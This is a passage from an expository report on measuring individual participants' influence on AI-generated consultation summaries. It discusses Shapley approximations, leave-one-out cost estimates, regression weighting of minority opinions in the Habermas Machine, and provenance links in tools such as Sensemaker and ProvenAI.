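Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, compared several of these shortcuts with exact Shapley values. They chose 24 Amazon products and wrote two questions about each, such as how good a wireless controller's quality was. For each question, they took the eight reviews whose embeddings were closest to it and had GPT-4o write a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets. GPT-4o also scored each summary from 0 to 10 on how fully it conveyed the important information about the product, and they averaged four scores per summary. This cost about \$1.30 per question.

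Their own shortcut, Cluster Shapley, treats similar reviews as a single participant. It groups the reviews so that no two in a cluster have embeddings further apart than a chosen limit, then joins each cluster's reviews into one text. It calculates exact Shapley values for the clusters and divides each cluster's value equally among its members. For the controller, a limit of 0.05 produced six clusters, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Two of the reviews praised the low price but said little about quality. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the shortcut gave both 0.58.

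Across the 48 questions, the average review was worth 1.08 points. When each method could use only a few subsets, Cluster Shapley was wrong by about 0.2 points on average, while permutation sampling, its truncated version and Kernel SHAP were wrong by more than 0.4. Cluster Shapley's advantage disappeared at around 150 subsets, because by then many clusters contained only one review.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested two rules that need no extra summaries. Giving all eight reviews equal shares produced an average error of 158 percent, while dividing the score according to how closely each review matched the question produced an error of 32 percent. But in points, the two rules did almost equally well, with average errors of 0.33 and 0.34. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is near zero, so a few reviews with almost no value may explain much of the 158 percent. Equal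 shares also had a smaller error in points than the sampling methods did with few subsets. An organiser who can generate only a handful of statements might therefore get worse estimates from random sampling than from assuming that everyone contributed equally.

These errors exclude most of the randomness in the process, because the researchers generated one summary per subset and reused it for every method. In a separate test with repeated runs, differences between summaries caused about 53 percent of the variance in scores and inconsistent scoring caused 47 percent. In an example of inconsistent scoring from *MaxShapley*, a language model gave two equivalent answers scores of 1.0 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan wrote the summaries with a smaller Gemini model instead of GPT-4o, the reviews' values typically changed by 0.28 points, more than the error of a rough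 Cluster Shapley estimate.

Another test used 30 reviews per question, but with invented scores in which every review added a fixed amount, plus noise. Contributions that add up this way don't overlap, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would work in a consultation where many people agree.

The study assigns a value to reviews to pay the people who write them. It does not test whether a summary treats opinions fairly, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that the Shapley value is only one notion of fairness. They consider it an advantage that reviews repeating the same information earn less, because this encourages people to write something new. In a consultation, however, people repeat a request to show how much support it has.

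Dividing a cluster's value equally is also a poor way to investigate a complaint. Suppose a model uses an argument from one participant and omits a similar opinion from another. Cluster Shapley gives both the same value because it assumes that similar texts have similar effects, which is the assumption the second participant would be disputing. And since embeddings often place a statement close to its negation, supporters and opponents of a cycle lane could receive the same value.

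### How quickly the effect shrinks

In the repeated runs on product reviews, noise gave a summary's score a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, roughly half the value of an average review. If a summary of 500 reviews received a similar total score, the average review would be worth 0.017 points, about a thirtieth of that standard deviation.

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, and it is possible to work out how many runs that takes. Suppose an organiser generates $k$ statements with a person's contribution and $k$ without it, and that scores within each set have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect $\delta$ at the 5 percent level, $\delta$ must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for $k$ gives

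$$k = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If removing one of five people changes the score by one standard deviation, so that $\delta = \sigma$, each set needs about 16 statements.

For larger groups, assume that the effect shrinks as it does in a mean. Removing $g$ people whose average answer is $\bar{x}_G$ from a group of $n$ people with mean $m$ moves the mean by

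$$m - m_{-G} = \frac{g}{n-g}\,(\bar{x}_G - m).$$

With $g = 1$, this is the formula from the library budget. Removing one of five people moves the mean by 1/4 of the gap between that person and the mean, while removing one of 500 moves it by 1/499 of the gap. The effect is about 125 times smaller (499/4). The number of runs needed grows with the square of that factor, so it is about 15,600 times larger.

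| Who is removed | Movement of the mean, as a share of the gap | Statements needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 1 of 50 | 1/49 | 2,400 |
| 1 of 500 | 1/499 | 244,000 |
| 10 of 500 | 1/49 | 2,400 |
| 50 of 500 | 1/9 | 80 |

Testing all 500 people one at a time would take more than 120 million statements. Investigating even one person's complaint would take two sets of 244,000, which would cost roughly \$2,500 at half a cent per statement. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about that much for each summary of a few short reviews, but 500 opinions make a much longer input, so the actual cost would be higher.

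Research on training data faces the same difficulty. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024. In each of 50 rounds, it trained one small language model on all the examples and 50 with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The models in a round shared the same starting values and order of examples, which reduced the differences between them that the missing example didn't cause. If an organiser shared randomness within pairs of statements in the same way, and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the 244,000 would fall to about 24,000. But a correlation that high seems optimistic, because two generated texts tend to drift apart after the first word that differs.

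Reusing statements across participants reduces the number needed far more. Brajovic and colleagues describe a design for training data that draws random subsets and, for each example, compares the runs that included it with the runs that didn't. In a consultation, each statement would provide information about all 500 people. If each subset contained about half of them, the assumptions above imply that roughly 120,000 statements would be enough for everybody, about a thousandth of the number needed for separate removals. However, this would measure a person's effect on statements written for about 250 people, while a participant's complaint is about the statement written for all 500.

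### Why a text may not behave like a mean

The figure of 244,000 assumes that everyone has a small effect of the same kind. In a generated text, a few people may have a large effect and most people none. Suppose the system mentions every theme that somebody raises, and C is the only one of 500 participants to ask for parking. Removing C removes parking from the statement, however many others took part, and ten runs in each set would be plenty to show this. If 99 participants ask for cycle lanes, removing one of them doesn't change whether the statement mentions cycle lanes, so even millions of runs would show no effect.

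The average participant's effect may still shrink about as fast as it would in a mean. A summary with room for 20 points cannot include 500 different ones, so most people with a unique point will have it left out. But the average doesn't show how much a particular person affected the statement. If a participant complains about a specific request that nobody else made, a few dozen runs are a sensible start. If the complaint is about weight on a question that hundreds of people answered in similar ways, the larger numbers of runs are probably more realistic.

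The noise may also change with the size of the group. In the tests on product reviews, the scores of summaries based on all five reviews had a variance of 0.04, while the average over all subsets was 0.25. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. But scores near the maximum of 10 have little room to vary, so the low variance may come from the scale rather than the summaries.

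### Removing whole groups

Removing 50 similar contributions at once has a much larger effect than removing one. The figure of 80 runs in the table holds if the cluster's average view is as far from the overall mean as the single person's view was in the group of five. Testing ten clusters of 50 would take 880 statements, because every comparison can reuse the same set of statements generated from all 500 people's contributions. A Bonferroni correction for the ten tests would raise the total to about 1,500.

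Group removal also solves the problem of overlap. Brajovic and colleagues trained a small classifier on eight examples in four clusters. Removing a single example mattered only when it was the sole member of its cluster, but removing any whole cluster made the classifier misclassify that cluster's test cases. Likewise, removing all 99 cyclists would show whether the statement includes cycle lanes because of them.

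The result then applies to the cluster as a whole and may not apply to each member. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example in which two people ask a railway company how to book tickets and a third asks for a cancellation and refund. The generated summary of the cluster is "Questions about booking train tickets." Removing all three messages would remove that summary, so the cluster has influence, but the person who wants a refund has no influence on it.

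Testing the members of an influential cluster one by one often won't help, because each may repeat what the others said. *AttriBoT* includes a hierarchical method that speeds up leave-one-out calculations by working from larger parts of a text to smaller ones. In a consultation, this search could find an influential cluster but no influential members. It may be more useful to remove the whole cluster and then put back only the person who complained. If cycle lanes reappear in the statement, the model can pick up the request from that person's text. If they don't reappear, but do when another member is put back instead, the complaint deserves a closer look. The comparison with other members is essential because a summariser might leave out any request made by only one person.

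The result of removing a group also depends on who or what drew the clusters. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to name the main argument of each of the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food certain shops must stock, using five wordings of the instructions. On average, Mistral-Medium produced 137 different themes, Llama-3.3-70B 162, Gemini-3.1-pro 232 and GPT-5.4 237. All four distinguished support from opposition about equally well, with average accuracies between 93 and 96 percent on the comments that people had labelled.

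The theme names overlapped very little. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap averaged 0.13 between two lists from the same model and 0.03 between lists from different models. Najera and colleagues point out that some of this may be because two models can use different names for the same theme. The difference in the number of themes matters either way, because smaller clusters have smaller effects. Under the table's assumptions, if all of a model's themes were equally large, detecting the effect of one theme would require about 18,000 statements per set for Mistral and about 55,000 for GPT-5.4.

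Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories written by experts made them agree more, but Najera and colleagues argue that this suppressed their differences without resolving them. An organiser who tries several ways of clustering can probably find one that makes a certain group seem influential, or one that doesn't. Organisers should therefore fix the clusters before generating any statements and let participants see which cluster they are in. They could also repeat the test with clusters from another model.

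### Long inputs and summaries of summaries

In a large consultation, a contribution may also be left out because of its position in the input. Ma cites a 2023 study by Liu and others in which models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. More recently, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* reported that five models systematically left out speeches from the middle of European Parliament debates. Those summaries had to attribute arguments to individual speakers, so the same may not happen in a consultation summary that names nobody.

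Summarising in stages can help. In the parliamentary study, the models first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals, then combined these summaries into one. This significantly reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models, although differences between political groups and between languages remained. The study cites earlier work in which summarising in stages helped with scientific articles but made results worse for every other kind of text tested. The researchers think the stages have to follow meaningful divisions, such as individual speeches, rather than arbitrary cuts.

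When opinions are summarised in batches, an arbitrary division can determine which ones reach the final stage. Suppose an organiser divides 500 opinions into ten batches of 50, has the model list the five most common topics in each, then merges the lists. Ten people want benches. If all ten are in the same batch, benches will probably be on its list. If each batch contains one of them, benches may be missing from every list, in which case the final stage never receives the request. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) warns that separate batches can omit topics that are important overall and may use different names for the same topic. It recommends that each batch pass on at least as many topics as the final list will contain, and preferably more, since several may be duplicates.

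Stages do make it easier to check a complaint about one participant's influence. A participant can affect the final statement only through the summary of their own batch, so the organiser can start by regenerating that summary with and without their contribution. Under the assumptions in the table, removing one of 50 people takes about 2,400 runs per set instead of 244,000. If the batch summary doesn't depend on the participant, neither does the final statement. For this to work, everyone else must stay in the same batch. If the software fills the gap by moving each later opinion up one place, the first person in every later batch moves to the previous batch, and the test also measures the effect of those moves.

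## Inferring influence from the finished text

Some researchers estimate influence using only the participants' contributions and the finished statement. Anyone who has these texts can use this approach, even if they can't regenerate the statement. Participants usually can't regenerate it, and sometimes the organiser can't either, for instance because the company behind the model has withdrawn the model. The main example for collective statements is Tessler and colleagues' analysis of the Habermas Machine, in which they report how much weight minority opinions had in its statements.

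### Giving each text a position

For this analysis, Tessler and colleagues needed a number for how far each text leaned towards one side of its question. They started from the 768-number embeddings of the opinions and group statements, produced with the model Sentence-T5. For each question, they also embedded one sentence that agreed with a proposal, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed with it.

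The straight line through these two embeddings is the question's position axis. A text's position is the point on that line nearest to its embedding. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$, and $a$ and $d$ are those of the agreeing and disagreeing sentences, one way to write the position is

$$p(x) = \frac{(e(x)-d)\cdot(a-d)}{(a-d)\cdot(a-d)},$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The disagreeing sentence gets 0 and the agreeing sentence gets 1. The score leaves out whatever else the embedding records, including most of a participant's reasons.

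As a check, the researchers compared the position of each participant's opinion with that person's rating, before the discussion, of how strongly they agreed with the proposal. The correlation was 0.64, so the positions account for about 41 percent of the variation in the ratings.

Using an axis avoids some of the trouble that embeddings have with opposing views. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested a model from the Sentence-T5 family on data from online deliberations. Each test compared a participant's text with two statements, one of which the participant had rated higher. The higher-rated statement was closer to the participant's text, by cosine similarity, in 65.2 percent of tests. They then had GPT-4o write 875 harder tests, in which one statement kept the participant's opinion in new words and the other kept the words but reversed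 the opinion. The statement that kept the opinion was closer in 48.3 percent of these tests, about the same as guessing.

In one of these tests, the reversed opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while the paraphrase had 0.82. When Blair and colleagues kept only the few directions in the embedding that best predicted people's votes on the topic, the reversed opinion's score fell to −0.74 and the paraphrase's rose to 0.99.

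The position axis also discards most of the embedding, so the 48.3 percent doesn't apply to it directly. But Tessler and colleagues drew their axis between two sentences rather than learning it from votes. Those sentences differ in wording as well as opinion, because one contains "disagree" and "not". The axis may therefore place a supporter who writes in negatives ("we cannot go on without higher taxes") too close to the opponents.

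### The weights for majorities and minorities

The researchers counted participants as the minority if their ratings from before the discussion fell on the less popular side of neutral within their group. A participant could be in the minority in a group of five while holding a view that most of the country shares. The main tests included 1,047 discussions, 803 of which began with disagreement in the group.

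The researchers then modelled the statement's position as a weighted average of the positions of the group's opinions:

$$p(\text{statement}) \approx \sum_i w_i\,p(o_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $o_i$ is the opinion of person $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. They fitted this model separately for groups with different splits, such as one person against four or two against three. For each split they added up the weights of the minority's opinions, and finally they averaged the totals.

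| | Minority's share of the group | Minority's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Initial statements | 29% | 0.29 |
| Revised statements | 29% | 0.36 (standard error 0.03) |

The initial statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the minority's size. The revised statements gave them more weight, 0.36, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42. At 0.36, each minority opinion counted for about 1.4 times as much as each majority opinion.

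Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority and so draws critiques from the minority, and that the machine then uses those critiques to revise it. In the abstract on Google DeepMind's website, they conclude that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority's position. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries of 1,000 opinions represented minorities worse than other participants, but that study measured representation and defined minorities differently.

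### A regression small enough to do by hand

Suppose four groups of five each have one person in the minority. To keep the calculation short, let $M$ be the average position of the four people in the majority, $m$ the position of the fifth, and $y$ the position of the statement. If $w$ is the minority's weight, the model becomes $y = wm + (1-w)M$. The weight that fits the four groups best is

$$w = \frac{\sum (m-M)(y-M)}{\sum (m-M)^2},$$

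where each sum runs over the groups.

| Group | Majority, $M$ | Minority, $m$ | Statement, $y$ | Weight that fits this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.4 |

The two sides are 0.6 apart in every group, so the denominator is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Groups 2 and 4 each add 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 to the numerator, and groups 1 and 3 add nothing. The result is 0.288/1.44 = 0.2, which equals the minority's one-in-five share of participants. An organiser could truthfully report that these statements weighted minorities in proportion to their size, even though the statements for groups 1 and 3 match the majority's position exactly.

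### Why a weight is not an effect

Now suppose a different machine ignores every opinion and always writes a neutral statement with a position of 0.5. The weights that fit the four groups become 0.5, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.5. The regression gives the minority, one person in five, a weight of 0.5, even though removing any participant would not change the statement.

This happens because the participants' weights have to add up to 1, so none of the weight can go to the language model's own default. All four neutral statements also lie between the positions of the two sides. Tessler and colleagues found that 96 percent of the real statements fell within the range of their group's opinions, and they describe the statements as compromises. But a model that always wrote something moderate, whatever the participants' opinions, would also do well on that measure whenever a group was divided.

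The same problem makes the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 harder to interpret. The minority's critiques may have moved the statements, or the model may write more moderately whenever it revises a text, regardless of what the critiques request. Either would bring the statement closer to the minority. The experiment that withheld everyone's critiques can't distinguish these explanations, because it didn't separate the minority's critiques from the majority's. An organiser could test the second explanation by having the model revise the statement using critiques from an unrelated group. It would also help to add a term to the regression for the statement the model writes when given no opinions.

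The regression also can't reliably divide weight between participants with similar opinions. Suppose A and B ask for cycle lanes in almost the same words, and the best fit gives them a total weight of 0.4. Giving all of it to A, all of it to B or half to each fits almost equally well, so tiny differences in wording can determine the split. Tessler and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting only the minority's total weight, which is more stable than its members' individual weights.

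Even when people disagree, their influence can be impossible to separate on a single axis. If five opinions have positions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and the statement is at 0.6, equal weights of 0.2 fit perfectly, but so does a weight of 1 for the middle person, or 0.5 for each of the two people at the ends and 0 for everyone else. Using all 768 numbers would usually narrow down the possible weights, but it would also bring back the differences in style and wording that the axis was meant to exclude.

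Errors in the position scores also pull the estimate of a minority's weight toward its share of the group. If the scores were pure noise, the regression would fit best with equal weights for everyone, because a plain average cancels the most noise. A minority of 29 percent would then get a weight of 0.29. If noise made up half of the variation in the measured gaps between the two sides, a true weight of 0.19 for that minority would appear as 0.24, and a true weight of 0.43 as 0.36. This assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for everyone.

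Noise would partly hide any bias, so the result for the initial statements is weaker evidence of proportional treatment than it looks. But noise alone could not produce the 0.36, and the true weight of minority opinions in the revised statements may be even higher.

### The criticism that the finding is an average

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the result for minorities is an empirical finding that holds only on average. It doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular discussion. In the four groups above, the average weight is 0.2, but two minorities have a weight of zero. The standard error of 0.03 doesn't rule out such cases, because it measures uncertainty about the average, not how much the groups differ.

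Chooi and colleagues also give a reason to expect such cases. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose the winning statement, can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They propose a selection rule that would guarantee minorities of every size some protection in each discussion.

Tessler and colleagues conceded part of this criticism before it appeared, in their January 2026 paper. They wrote that designing a system to be fair is unlikely to guarantee fairness in any formal sense, and called for continued monitoring and human intervention. They also suggested applying the embedding analysis to the machine's drafts, to see whether the drafts together reflect the range of views in the group. That would help a participant whose side lost because no draft expressed its view.

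The same paper calls the embedding measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas that go beyond combining the initial opinions. For example, the regression would divide the compulsory voting statement's position in the embedding space among the five participants, although none of them proposed raising turnout without coercion.

The criticism seems right, and it applies more strongly to individuals than to minorities. Like the average from the omission experiments, these weights can't settle one participant's complaint.

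### Tracing words and ideas to the people who introduced them

An alternative to estimating weights is to find who first used a word or idea that ended up in the final text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* for a game in which people and AI agents described the same abstract shape. Each session had 24 players and 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired players at random, and each wrote a one-sentence description before seeing their partner's. Over time, players tended to settle on shared ways of describing the shape.

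The researchers treated a word as part of the final consensus if it appeared in every one of the last five rounds. They found the round in which it first appeared and counted how often agents and humans used it in the three rounds starting there. Because the two groups differed in size, they divided each count by that group's share of the players. If $u_A$ and $u_H$ are the counts for agents and humans, and $p_A$ and $p_H$ their shares of the players, the agents' score for the word is

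$$s = \frac{u_A/p_A}{u_A/p_A + u_H/p_H}.$$

A score of 0 means only humans used the word early on, 1 means only agents did, and 0.5 means the two groups used it equally often relative to their size. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to words that the players used more often in the last five rounds.

They traced ideas in a similar way. A program broke each description into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then grouped similar descriptions into clusters. The researchers scored each lasting cluster by who had used it in the three rounds after it first appeared.

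When agents made up a third of the players, their score for words was 60.7 percent. When they made up three quarters, their score for ideas was 100 percent. Chen and colleagues describe the first figure as the share of the final words that the agents contributed, but it isn't a share, because 50 percent is parity under their formula. In that group, a single word with a score of 60.7 percent would have had about 44 percent of its early uses from agents. Agents therefore still had more of the early use than their third of the group would predict.

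The formula works poorly for individuals. Suppose two of five participants each use a word once and nobody else uses it. Each scores (1/0.2)/(1/0.2 + 1/0.8), or 0.8, so their scores for that one word add up to 1.6. In a consultation with 500 people, the same two participants would each score 0.998, as if each had introduced the word almost alone. An organiser would do better to list everyone who used the word.

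Most consultations also lack the rounds that this method relies on, since the model receives all the opinions at once. In the Habermas Machine, however, participants submit opinions, the model writes a first statement, participants critique it and the model revises it. If a word first appears in one person's critique and then in the revised statement, that critique is a plausible source. If no participant used the word, it probably came from the language model, so the model must also be included as a possible source.

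If a participant was the first to use a word that appears in the statement, that doesn't prove the word would be missing without them. Chen and colleagues note that agents with the same training tend to produce similar terms independently, and the model that writes a statement might likewise have produced the word without the participant's input. A match on a common word such as "fair" is therefore almost worthless as evidence of influence, while a match on an unusual request, such as benches outside the library, is much stronger evidence. An organiser who can still run the system could test such a match by regenerating the revised statement several times without the participant's critique and counting how often the benches still appear.

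## Links from sentences to the contributions behind them

Comparing the finished statement with the inputs can suggest that a request for benches came from a particular critique, but can't confirm it. A system can instead record provenance links while it runs. A provenance link is a stored connection from a sentence or clause of the statement to the contributions that supposedly support it. Recording links takes very little computation compared with regenerating the statement thousands of times, and some consultation tools already provide them. But a contribution can support a sentence without having affected it.

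### What consultation tools record

Before language models wrote its reports, Polis didn't need links from sentences to contributions, because the reports quoted participants' statements word for word. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes how the automated reports select the statements that best distinguish groups of voters and those on which the groups agree. The University of Melbourne's *Polis automatic report* directs participants to a section at the end that lists every approved statement, so anyone can look for their own.

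When a language model writes the report, participants' own words may not appear in it. Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, built a tool called Sensemaker that uses a language model to summarise Polis conversations. One of its first large uses was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, nearly 8,000 residents took part and responded to one another's ideas more than a million times.

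Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* explains how the model sorts comments into topics and subtopics. For each subtopic, the model describes up to five themes, using the text of all the comments and none of the votes. It also writes a section on common ground and one on differences of opinion. For these two sections, the software selects comments by their votes alone, and the model summarises the selected ones. In these two sections, the report includes links that show the original comment and its votes when a reader hovers over them.

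The documentation describes links only for those two sections. A participant whose idea went into a theme may therefore have no link to follow. The overview at the top of the report, probably the part most people read, draws on the themes and not on the two sections with links.

In Jigsaw's software, each part of a summary has a text and an optional list of comment numbers. *Interface SummaryContent* defines the listed comments as "representative" of the text and allows an empty list for connecting phrases. Jigsaw also has a rule that any part containing a claim should have representative comments. The lists are therefore meant to give examples, and leaving a comment out of one isn't necessarily an error.

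Jigsaw doesn't specify whether the model adds the numbers as it writes or another step adds them later. But it describes the links as showing which comments the model referenced, which suggests the model adds them as it writes.

A newer set of Jigsaw's tools starts the record earlier, before the model writes any summaries. According to Cosla, which maintains an unofficial version of the tools, the model first extracts quotes from each response and assigns every quote a topic and an opinion. The software saves these in a table with the participant's number and full response. The model then summarises the quotes for each opinion, combines those summaries into one for the topic, and writes the overview from the topic summaries. The table links each participant's quotes to opinions, but Cosla describes no links from individual sentences to quotes.

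Talk to the City, from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, also groups people's answers before summarising them. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Talk to the City* (2023) describes it as arranging similar arguments into clusters. Participants can use the clusters to trace roughly where their arguments were used, but several sentences may draw on the same cluster.

Software can also create links after the writing is finished, by searching the contributions for the closest match. *Quote Verification Approach* describes a tool that checks quotes this way. It scores how many words a quote shares with the best-matching passage and how similar their embeddings are. The tool treats the quote as verbatim if both scores are high, treats it as a paraphrase that a person should review if only the embeddings are similar, and rejects it as invented if both scores are low. A quote with an added "not" would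 probably score highly on both, as the reversed statement about Mill Road did, so this kind of check could approve a quote that says the opposite of what the participant wrote.

### How accurate the links are

Jigsaw has checked Sensemaker's text for invented content, by hand and with automated raters, but its documentation gives no error rate. Jigsaw reports that Sensemaker assigns comments to the same topics about 90 percent of the time when it is rerun, so the topic assigned to roughly one comment in ten may depend on the run.

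The published results from real consultations measure how people responded to the reports, not whether the links are correct. In Bowling Green, 90 percent of the local leaders Jigsaw surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted, and on average they estimated that the report had saved them 28 days of reading. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports on conversations with more than 2,500 Americans, over 90 percent of whom felt the summary represented their opinions. This figure for representation comes from the developer. People can also feel represented by a summary with wrong links and dislike one with correct links.

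An organiser can check links by reading a random sample. If all 60 links in a sample lead to comments that support their sentences, the share of wrong links is probably below 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the 60 statements without benches. Finding missing links takes far more work, because somebody has to compare each sentence with every comment.

Even a correct link can mislead about how much support there is. Three comments in favour of cycle lanes are enough to support "some residents want cycle lanes", but "most residents want cycle lanes" requires a count. Sarkar (2026) warns that readers who see the label "supported" may not ask how the source supports the claim, and proposes distinguishing several kinds of support. Sensemaker partly does this by showing the votes on each linked comment.

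Those votes also influenced the statement in a way that links don't show. Bowling Green's residents voted more than 125 times each on average, and their votes determined which comments the model summarised as common ground. A link leads to the person who wrote a comment, but not to the people whose votes got it into the summary.

One of Sensemaker's rules could let a vote against a comment help get it into the report. The tool leaves comments with fewer than 20 votes out of the common ground and differences sections, because a few votes are poor evidence of wide support. A comment with 19 votes in favour and none against is therefore excluded. If a twentieth person votes against it, it becomes eligible, and the tool may well present it as common ground because 95 percent of the votes are in favour.

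### Supporting a sentence and causing it

A contribution supports a sentence if it is a good reason to believe the sentence. It caused the sentence if the sentence would have been absent or different without it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. For example, a false item in an agent's memory may cause an action without being a good reason for it.

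Both mismatches can occur in a consultation. When two people ask for cycle lanes, each request supports the sentence "residents want cycle lanes", but neither caused it. A sarcastic comment that the model takes literally can cause a sentence without supporting it.

A reader can check support by comparing the comment with the sentence, but checking cause still requires a regeneration.

### ProvenAI's test

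The clearest attempt to compare links with removals comes from question answering rather than collective statements. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. For each question, the system found ten passages and gave them to a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The model wrote an answer and named at most two passages it relied on.

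To measure a passage's influence, the system removes it and generates the answer again. Let $a$ and $C$ be the original answer and set of citations, and $a_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ the ones without passage $i$. The removal score is

$$\phi_i = 0.8\,\big[1 - J(a, a_{-i})\big] + 0.2\,\big[1 - J(C, C_{-i})\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, applied to the words of the two answers and then to their citations. If the two answers share half of their different words, and the model now cites passages 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the score is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.53.

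Each passage then gets one of four verdicts, depending on whether the answer cites it and whether its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is the median of the ten scores, unless that falls below a fixed minimum. The table gives Faizan and Alharthi's names for the verdicts and how many passages received each in their worked example.

| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
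|---|---|---|
| **The answer cites the passage** | Used: 1 | Hallucinated citation: 1 |
| **The answer doesn't cite it** | Uncited influential: 7 | Low influence: 1 |

In the example, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents, so checking the citations would have revealed no problem. But removing one of the cited documents changed the output too little to reach the threshold, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed it enough. Faizan and Alharthi call this the citation-influence gap. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more likely to answer "American".

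The ten scores averaged 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest was at least about 0.65. Removing the cited document with "weak" influence therefore also changed the output a great deal, and its influence was weak only compared with the others. If removing almost anything produces almost entirely different words, the model may simply be sensitive to any change in its prompt. Removing an irrelevant sentence as a control would help to show whether it is.

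Rewording also raises the score, as with other measures that count words. For example, "Yes" and "both were American" share no words, although here they mean the same thing.

The score also isn't fully independent of the citations it is supposed to check, because the model can't cite a passage that has been removed. If it originally cited two passages, removing one changes at least half of the list, which adds at least 0.1 to that passage's score even if the answer stays the same. An uncited passage gets no such increase. An organiser who adapts this method should therefore compare only the texts of the answers.

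Low scores can also be misleading. Suppose the model's preferred word has a probability of 90 percent with a passage and 60 percent without it. Software that always picks the most probable word writes the same answer both times, so removing the passage appears to have no effect. Faizan and Alharthi prove that when the model was confident, a changed answer implies a real shift in the probabilities, but they point out that an unchanged answer doesn't rule out a shift.

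This one example is the only evidence of a gap between citation and influence. Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removals, because testing ten passages means generating about eleven answers per question instead of one. Their results list an average influence of zero for the full run because they didn't measure it. We therefore don't know how often the gap occurs in question answering or in consultations.

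In the full run, the model's average score for citing the right documents was 71.6 percent, but only 53.5 percent of its answers were correct. So for at least 18 percent of the questions, the model cited at least one right document and still gave an answer that the researchers' program marked as wrong. In a consultation, a link to the right comment likewise doesn't guarantee that the sentence reports it correctly, so a participant who says "my view was misstated" may be complaining about a sentence that does link to their comment.

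### Where did my contribution go?

With a good record, a participant can search forwards, from their contribution to the text. In the pipeline that Cosla describes, the search could go through these steps:

| Step | What the record can show | How a contribution can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The topic and opinion assigned to each quote | The model assigns it to "Other", which final reports often exclude |
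| Quoting | The quote next to the full response | The quote omits part of the response, such as a condition |
| Summarising | Which quotes the model received for each opinion | The model receives the quote but doesn't use it |
| Publishing | Which topics and opinions the report displays | The organiser hides a topic or opinion |

If a participant's response can't be traced past the first step, that is strong evidence for the complaint "my view was ignored". If the organiser passes on only the file without the "Other" responses, the model that writes the summaries never receives the participant's words. The response could still have had some effect, because the model also used it to draw up the list of topics, but we can tell without regenerating anything that it can't have contributed an argument or a phrase.

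The quoting step helps show where a misstatement arose. Someone who wrote that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only can compare the extracted quote with their full response. If the quote leaves out "in local elections only", the mistake happened before the model began to summarise, and the organiser knows to fix the quoting step.

Failing a step is stronger evidence that a quote had no influence than passing every step is that it had some, because a quote can reach the model and still make no difference. Only rerunning the summarising step without the quote would show whether it did.

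### Why is this sentence here?

A backward search starts from a sentence and looks for the contributions behind it. In Sensemaker's common ground section, a reader can do this by moving the cursor once. The search works less well for an overview that the model wrote from summaries of other summaries. A sentence in such an overview may lead back to a topic, then to the opinions within it, then to several hundred quotes. Any of these quotes could have contributed to the sentence, but the search doesn't show which did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such connections "candidate" links, meaning that a contribution may have supplied content for the sentence but hasn't been shown to support it.

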